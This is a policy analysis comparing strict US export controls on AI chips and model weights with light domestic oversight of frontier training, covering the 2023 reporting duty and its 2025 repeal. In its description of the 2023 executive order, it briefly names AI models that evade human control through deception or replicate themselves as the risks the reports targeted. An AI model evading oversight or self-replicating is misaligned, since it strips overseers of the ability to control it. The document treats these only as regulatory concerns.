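# Strict Chip Controls Abroad and Light Oversight at Home in United States AI Compute Policy

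## The legal tools and the stated reasons for controlling AI computing power

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute". Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has tightened and loosened that policy several times since. An American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas needs no licence. The federal government required such companies to report their largest training runs from October 2023 until it dropped the requirement in January 2025. By late 2026, federal oversight of frontier models (those among or close to the most capable at the time) rested mainly on voluntary arrangements.

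Outward controls limit the chips, rented computing power and AI models that foreign persons and places may receive from the United States. Domestic oversight requires developers inside the country to report, test, undergo audits or obtain permission. Outward controls have been much stricter, and people disagree about why. Officials may fear a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or a loss of control over AI systems. They may want to stay ahead of China or help American firms sell their products. Or they may simply have used the legal powers they already had.

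### Why governments can control chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and any number of people can use the copies at once. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and whoever controls it can decide who uses it.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the standard case for regulating compute on this difference. Large training runs are hard to hide because they often take thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over, and anyone with access to a facility can count its chips and add up their speed. A handful of companies dominate the critical steps of designing chips, fabricating them, and making the extreme-ultraviolet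 lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with legal authority over those companies can reach most of the world's supply.

The same paper also describes the weaknesses of controlling compute. Better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing very little computing power. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Controlling compute is therefore a decent way to govern large general-purpose models, but it works poorly for small specialised ones.

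### How an export licence works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists the powers the agency draws from the Act: to keep a list of sensitive items, to prohibit unauthorised shipments of them, and to require licences.

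An exporter checks whether the item is on the control list, which covers AI chips under entry 3A090. The exporter also checks which country the item is going to, who will receive it, who owns the recipient, and what the recipient will do with it. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter has to apply to BIS, and shipping without approval breaks the law.

The duty still applies after a chip leaves the United States. It covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a foreign country. Under the BIS foreign direct product rule, it also covers many chips that companies make abroad with American technology or software. Without that rule, the controls would not cover most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, because factories in Taiwan make them.

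How officials review a license application matters as much as whether the exporter has to file one. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no default. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used all three. It set a presumption of denial for chips going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the Export Administration Regulations' list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Most other destinations got a presumption of approval, and certain items got case-by-case review. A buyer in a third country lost the presumption of approval if its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or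 a D:5 country. BIS can change the kind of review a chip gets by amending its own rule, without a vote in Congress.

The Entity List covers specific foreign companies, institutes and individuals rather than whole countries. The government lists those it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and a seller needs a licence to supply them, often even with goods that would otherwise need no licence.

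The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also issue rules quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, but the 2018 Act exempts export rules from that procedure. BIS put its first AI chip rule into force in October 2022 and invited comments afterwards. When some companies complained about the lack of consultation, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

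In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control list beyond hardware to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. BIS announced within months that it would not enforce that rule, and it formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule is still evidence of how far BIS thinks its authority goes. The EAR does not require an American company to get a licence to buy chips at home and train a model on them.

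### How the rules measure a chip and a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform from start to finish. A chip's power is a rate, measured in operations per second. The total equals the chip's peak rate multiplied by the number of chips, the seconds they run, and the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice.

The American company Nvidia introduced the H100, a data-centre chip, in 2022. It performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The federal reporting duty of 2023 used totals of this kind for training runs, while export rules rate individual chips because those are what cross the border.

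BIS's measure for chips is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied.

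At 8-bit precision the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in entry 3A090.

Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across levels of precision. Chips commonly run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and the multiplication cancels this out. The H100's 990 trillion operations at 16 bits, for example, give the same 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example that a chip can meet the 4,800 threshold with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers also quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

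If the threshold used TPP alone, chipmakers could avoid the controls by selling several smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits made with advanced manufacturing processes. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest part of the entry if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a counted area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, which puts it in the strictest category. If the area were 1,000 square millimetres, the density would be 3 and the chip would fall into a less strict category.

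TPP measures only peak arithmetic. AI work also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which is why BIS lists high-bandwidth memory separately. The agency has since begun to add up TPP across whole facilities as well. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which works out to about 760 H100s, for data centres that serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

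### The power to demand information at home

The nearest domestic counterpart is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote to keep industry ready for war. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its main powers: the president can make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and can pay for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Recent presidents have used it for vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy.

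The important part for AI is section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before an inquiry, officials must define its scope and make sure that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. If a company requests confidential treatment, they may not publish the information it provides unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

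The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, also sends American companies mandatory surveys under section 705. These surveys are usually about supply chains. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defence.

The power to require information is much weaker than the power to license, because a licence requirement lets the government say no. If a company in Nevada plans a very large training run, officials can use section 705 to make it describe its plans, and a court can order it to answer if it refuses. Once it has answered truthfully, it has met its obligation and the training can go ahead, however alarming the answer. The government gains knowledge, and perhaps time to find some other power to act with. By contrast,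 a company in Shanghai that wants a few hundred H100s gets none until BIS approves the sale.

The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, but most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the defence bill of December 2025 moved the deadline from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A House committee then voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would add five years. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August draft of a stopgap funding bill, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September, with funding until 11 December. Even if the Act lapsed, section 705 would let the president keep the power to obtain information for two more years.

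### Three reasons for the controls, and what each predicts

One stated reason for controlling compute is to reduce catastrophic risk. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use compute to see who is building powerful AI and to enforce rules against reckless or malicious development. One mechanism they explore would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start, though they stress that they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable. If this is the reason for the policy, the rules should depend on what a system can do, whatever its owner's nationality. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it was built in California. Defending tighter rules for foreigners on these grounds would require showing that foreign developers are more likely to misuse their systems or lose control of them. Having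 no rules at home would still be hard to justify.

**Rivalry with China.** The best-known official statement of this reason is *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), delivered three weeks before the first chip rules. Sullivan said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He said the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary and weaken its forces over time. He also cited $52 billion of public money for chipmaking at home. A policy with this aim should apply controls by nationality, including that of a buyer's parent company, and leave American developers free to advance quickly. The government should not trade the controls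 for revenue, because every advanced chip it lets China buy reduces the American lead.

**Commercial advantage.** Official statements are more guarded about commerce, and they present trade more as a limit on the controls than as their purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that in its October 2022 rule it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or "unduly interfere with commercial trade". When a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones, BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American products at a disadvantage. If commerce drives the policy, the rules should loosen when American sales are at stake, especially where a foreign competitor is ready to take the customer.

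One policy can serve several of these reasons, and officials seldom separate them. The same 2023 document mentions weapons of mass destruction, China's aim to surpass the American military, and American leadership in technology within a few paragraphs. Refusing to sell chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory would serve the first two reasons and do little harm to American leadership in technology.

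Concern about catastrophe, rivalry with China, and commercial interest favor different policies in harder cases. If an American company is about to train a model more capable than anything in China, someone worried about catastrophe would want to impose legal duties on it, while someone focused on rivalry or sales would have reason to leave it alone. If a Chinese company offers billions of dollars for a chip just above the threshold, someone focused on rivalry would refuse, and someone focused on sales would look for a way to agree. Someone worried about catastrophe would decide based on what the buyer could build with the chip and how carefully it would work. Officials' choices in such cases are still imperfect evidence of their motives, because officials can only use the powers they have, and the licensing power they had in 2022 applied to exports.

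## The 2023 reporting requirement for large training runs and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it on 1 November. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 led to a requirement that developers of the largest AI models report to the government.

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, whose section 705 lets the president demand information from companies.

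### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 covered companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

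These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do something dangerous, and what the company had done about the results

The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until those existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to build, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

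Section 4.2 separately required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to train one model together.

Much of the reporting requirement fits the catastrophic-risk rationale better than the others. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would have little reason to ask American companies whether their models could copy themselves.

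### The thresholds, with a worked example

Nobody knows for certain what a model can do before training it, so the order used compute as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered any computing cluster that sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second.

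Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice.

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

If the company stopped after 52 days, the total would be about 9 × 10^25 and the model would fall outside the duty.

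The company in this example would probably not have had to report its cluster. The order set its cluster threshold by peak speed, and 50,000 H100s peak at about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, half the threshold. But the order did not specify a precision, and at the H100's 8-bit speed the same chips would be almost exactly at the threshold. The export rules avoid this ambiguity by using TPP, which accounts for precision.

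Much smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold. At the same efficiency, 100 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in about 29 days. This lower threshold partly addressed the concern that narrow models can be dangerous without using much compute, but only for biology.

### What a report could not do

Section 4.2 set no safety standard and did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. It relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information but not stop a training run, so officials alarmed by a company's answer would have needed another legal power to intervene.

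The interim duty to report red-team results also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject, so careless developers may have had less to disclose than careful ones.

### The 2024 survey and the plan for quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Little else about reporting that year is public. BIS later referred to "companies that completed the survey", so at least some answered, but it did not say how many or describe their answers, which are generally confidential under section 705.

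In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer a request for clarification, though the seven-day deadline could be extended. A company with nothing new to report could file a short statement, and it could stop filing after seven consecutive quarters without covered activity.

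The proposal would have raised the minimum network speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre. Under that condition, a company could have avoided the cluster report by spreading its chips over neighbouring buildings. BIS also planned a separate survey for biological models and defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data.

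BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It also estimated that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The reporting requirement would therefore have applied mostly to the next generation of models.

The reasons BIS gave were more military than the questions it planned to ask. BIS said arms manufacturers were starting to build AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply suitable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to know whether it should "stimulate development" of such models. It justified questions about biological weapons and self-replication partly by saying that the government might need to invest in the defence industry to counteract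 those capabilities. BIS probably gave military reasons because the Defense Production Act allowed it to collect safety information only by connecting it to national defence.

### Was it too burdensome?

The industry objected mostly to the paperwork. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, supported the aim of safe and reliable models but called quarterly reports too heavy a burden. It wanted reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, a safer way to file than email, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and consistent guidance on how to measure compute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports. It pointed out that each one would need work from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand for compute, and handle legal matters.

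Both groups thought BIS had underestimated the work. BIS expected 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is about a sixth of one full-time job. The groups may well have been right, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two extra full-time employees. That cost would be small compared with the cost of training. The 58-day run in the example above uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

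The dispute over frequency mattered because a company could plan and finish a training run between reports. If a company decided in late April to start the 58-day run on 1 May, it would finish on 28 June, and BIS would first learn of it from the July filing. Companies usually plan runs of this size well ahead, so most would have appeared in an earlier report. But with annual reports, many more runs could start and finish before the government learned of them.

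Other critics objected to BIS's use of compute as the measure. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that compute is a poor guide to risk and that the thresholds could miss capable models trained with less of it. It also worried about open-source projects, where it can be hard to say who owns or possesses a model. The criticism of compute is partly fair, but a threshold based on performance would have required testing each model first, and the government would have lost its early notice of planned runs.

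Some groups wanted BIS to go ahead with the rule or go further. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, supported it in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended adding a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and outside parties. That would have helped with a weakness of the scheme, under which BIS would have heard about each model only from the company that built it.

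### Was it lawful?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law from the Korean War, that AI was not an emergency, and that BIS should not use the Act to demand reports indefinitely. Several prominent Republican politicians had made similar complaints about the executive order.

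Bullock (2024) made the opposing case in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Section 705 is broadly worded, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had also surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Bullock argued that nothing in the text prevents a survey from being continuous.

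He did acknowledge that the scheme was new. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry. Discomfort with peacetime use dated back to at least 1992, when President George H.W. Bush complained, after signing a renewal of the Act, that collecting industrial data this way would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses.

Bullock's argument that BIS could survey AI developers seems strong, but the law may not have supported every question BIS might later have asked. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope of an inquiry beforehand, while BIS proposed to question companies every quarter with no end date, on topics that "may not be limited to" those it listed. A court might have upheld the reporting requirement but struck out some questions. The developers best placed to sue showed little interest in doing so. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected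 to compulsory reporting itself. Bullock found that Anthropic asked in its comment for reports twice a year and more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted BIS to limit what it collected and how it used the information.

### What the government stood to learn

The leading developers had already promised to share some safety information voluntarily, but each company decides what to share and when. Section 705 lets the government choose the questions and makes it a crime to refuse to answer. Bullock also thought that BIS would gradually learn which information mattered and how to interpret it, knowledge it would need if Congress ever passed a stronger law.

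Section 4.2 was the government's only general, mandatory source of information about frontier training inside the United States. An intelligence agency might learn about a Chinese training run, and a customs officer might find smuggled chips, but neither would normally find out what an American company planned to train. Officials would have learned from the reports how many such runs were coming and how well the companies protected the model weights from theft. Protecting the weights also matters to anyone worried about China, since someone who steals a model gets the result of the training without needing the chips.

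This benefit was modest, but there is little evidence that the requirement seriously burdened developers. The trade groups that complained about it mostly asked for fewer reports.

### The repeal

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda from the previous administration that the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled. The opening paragraphs of the new order contain complaints about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, but no reason specific to AI.

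The White House gave its reasons three days later. *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), described Biden's order as "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

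In the fact sheet, the White House based its case on innovation and leadership, which fits the commercial rationale and the rivalry with China. The fact sheet did not single out the reporting duty, estimate its cost, or say that it exceeded the authority of the Defense Production Act or that the reports had been useless. The White House also did not discuss what the government would lose by no longer knowing about large training runs.

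BIS had not finished its quarterly reporting rule by then. Executive Order 14179 told White House officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The reporting rule never took effect. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency issues a final version, so it matters little whether BIS formally withdrew this one.

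The government still had the power to demand reports after the repeal. BIS had relied on section 705 and on a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act, and both remained in force. The administration could have kept the reports while dropping the rest of Biden's order, perhaps requiring them once a year as the Chamber of Commerce had suggested, but it chose not to.

### What survived, and federal reporting in 2026

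Part of the legal basis for checking foreign users of American cloud services also survived. Biden's order had relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which President Obama declared in 2015, to call for reports on foreign customers who trained large models in American data centres. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that the emergency remained in effect.

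The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation under another name. The Commerce Department had announced the institute, part of NIST, days after Biden signed his order. It worked on testing methods and examined new models with their developers' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The institute had never been able to compel anyone, so the revocation took away no enforcement power.

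In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department gave more weight to American competitiveness and to assessing foreign AI systems. CAISI remained responsible for evaluating models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the consulting firm EY, it reached voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to frontier models before release.

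This kind of access is better than a report in one way, because government staff can test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's results. But CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it, and a developer can decline to take part. The agreements do not replace a duty to disclose planned training runs and large clusters.

No standing federal duty to report large training runs appears to have replaced section 4.2 by December 2026. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brings back some similar tasks for federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing or preclearance. The BIS rule of November 2026 is compulsory, but it concerns foreign companies' use of computing power. The state laws that have adopted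 the 10^26 threshold create no duty to the federal government. BIS could still send American developers a mandatory survey under section 705, as it did in January 2024.

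## Chip licences abroad and reports at home under President Biden

By the time Joe Biden left office, the United States already controlled chip exports far more strictly than it oversaw AI development at home. His administration tightened the chip rules in 2022, 2023, 2024 and again in its final week, each time keeping or extending its power to refuse an export. It never required more than a report from an American company training a frontier model.

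### From the first chip rules to the memory controls

BIS announced its first AI chip rules on 7 October 2022, a year before Biden's order on AI. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power, which BIS calculated much as it now calculates TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of data exchange mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links waste much of the chips' speed. BIS presumed it would deny licences to Chinese companies, but it looked case by case at applications from American and some allied companies operating in China.

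The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a strategy of "chokepoints", in which BIS restricted chips as well as chipmaking equipment, parts for it, and design software, because the United States and its allies were well ahead in all four.

Nvidia soon found a way around the chip threshold. Its A100, a common training chip at the time, needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, which had the same score but could be sold without a licence because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists the chips Nvidia modified for Chinese buyers. BIS came to believe that its rules still let China buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best ones, according to *Insight into the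 U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from the think tank CSIS.

In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the test of link speed. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its links were, which put the A800 under control. BIS added performance density to catch smaller chips, and it created a less strict category for two groups:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
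- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For chips in this category, and for powerful chips not meant for data centres, an exporter to China could notify BIS 25 days in advance instead of applying for a licence straight away. Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay just below these limits.

The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to all of Country Group D:5 and dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though BIS reviewed applications for countries outside D:5 with a presumption of approval. The revision also required a licence for sales in third countries to companies with headquarters in China or Macau (National Law Review, 2026). Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

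CSIS cites research by another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which found that despite the controls, blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting access to restricted chips through smugglers and cloud rentals.

In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The rule covered memory that moved more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It applied to D:5 countries and Macau, and to companies from those places wherever they operated. BIS generally presumed it would deny applications, but a limited licence exception covered some less powerful memory. BIS also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity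 List. With these controls in place, a Chinese chipmaker with a good AI processor design would have trouble getting the memory and tools to produce it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule took effect that day, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Earlier chip rules had concentrated on China and countries that might pass chips on to it. This one required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was located and where it was headquartered.

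People usually describe the result as three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could buy chips there almost freely. Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where the presumption of denial remained. Tier 2 was every other country, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union.

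Most of the new restrictions applied to Tier 2 countries. BIS (2025) set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), but they are easier to understand as numbers of Nvidia H100s.

- A single customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.
- Each country could receive 790 million TPP in total under licences from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to that amount and deny applications beyond it.
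- A government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security could get its country's cap doubled.
- A company that met strict security standards could apply for "national validated end user" status. Its own allowance in each country would then rise every few months to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s, without counting towards the country's cap.

A Polish university that wanted 1,000 H100s could buy them without a licence. A Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would need one, and BIS would presume approval if Poland had used little of its allocation. If other buyers had already taken 40,000, the order would exceed the cap and BIS would refuse it, unless Poland had signed an agreement or the company had validated status.

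The chips allowed under the country cap could in theory have trained a model at the domestic reporting threshold in about two months. But American companies were building bigger clusters every year, and the caps would have kept most of the world from catching up. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the allowances for validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

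The rule also limited where American cloud companies could build. A company from Tier 1 could get "universal" validated status and then open data centres in Tier 2 without applying for each shipment. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, where it needed no licence to train frontier models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the arrangement would help companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home".

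### The licence for model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first American export control on AI model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, even if the public can use the model through a website or an app. The entry did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

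Sending weights under 4E091 to any foreign country required a licence. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could store them in Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries without one if the facility met BIS's security standards. BIS presumed it would deny licences for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. An American developer could therefore keep a copy of its model in its own secure data centre in Poland, but BIS would probably have denied it a licence to give that copy to a Polish company.

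BIS also claimed authority over model weights that foreign companies produced abroad using controlled chips. Gibson Dunn thought this would cover nearly every advanced closed model in the world, but doubted that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would know about it.

Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because restricting them would achieve little when an equally good model was free. The control could still apply to a company that trained an open model further and kept the result private. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the threshold for the further training at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

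The exemption meant that a developer could avoid the licence by publishing its weights. If a company in California trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would need permission to send the weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but it could post them online for everyone in Brazil and China to download. Publishing the weights would also lift the control on other companies' closed models if those models were trained with less compute than it took to match the published model. The exemption is hard to defend if the concern is that the model could help terrorists build a weapon, but it makes more sense if the aim is to preserve an American lead that companies were already protecting for commercial reasons.

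The security standards also applied only to data centres abroad. To qualify, a data centre had to keep the weights on dedicated machines, vet its staff, have no windows around its main servers, and either run guard patrols day and night or have an alarm system with a 15-minute response. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights, to prevent anyone from copying them. A developer that only stored its weights in its own building in Texas exported nothing, so the licence requirement gave BIS no way to impose those standards on it. Biden's order did require it to tell the government how it protected the weights.

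### The two sides compared

The export licence for model weights and the duty to report large training runs used nearly the same threshold, but exporters never had to comply with the licence requirement while the reporting duty was in force. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, almost four months before compliance with the Diffusion Rule would have begun. The comparison below therefore shows what the Biden administration was willing to impose abroad and at home, though only the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 had much practical effect.

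| | Chip rules of 2022 to 2024 | Licence for model weights (4E091) | Domestic reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding rules under the Export Control Reform Act | Binding rule under the same Act, with compliance due in May 2025 | Executive order and mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act; the quarterly rule remained a proposal |
| Trigger | Exporting chips, memory or tools above set technical limits | Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more | Developing a model with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data), or having a very large cluster |
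| Power to refuse | Yes, with a presumption of denial for most sales to China | Yes, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside Tier 1 | No |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Who was covered | Sellers and resellers of covered items, in the United States and abroad | Anyone exporting such weights, including foreign developers that used controlled chips | Developers and cluster owners; BIS expected no more than 15 companies |

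Officials can also fine an exporter without a criminal trial and bar it from exporting. The maximum fine is a standard amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Penalties at home are lighter, but the more important difference is that officials cannot refuse permission.

### Were the reports a first step?

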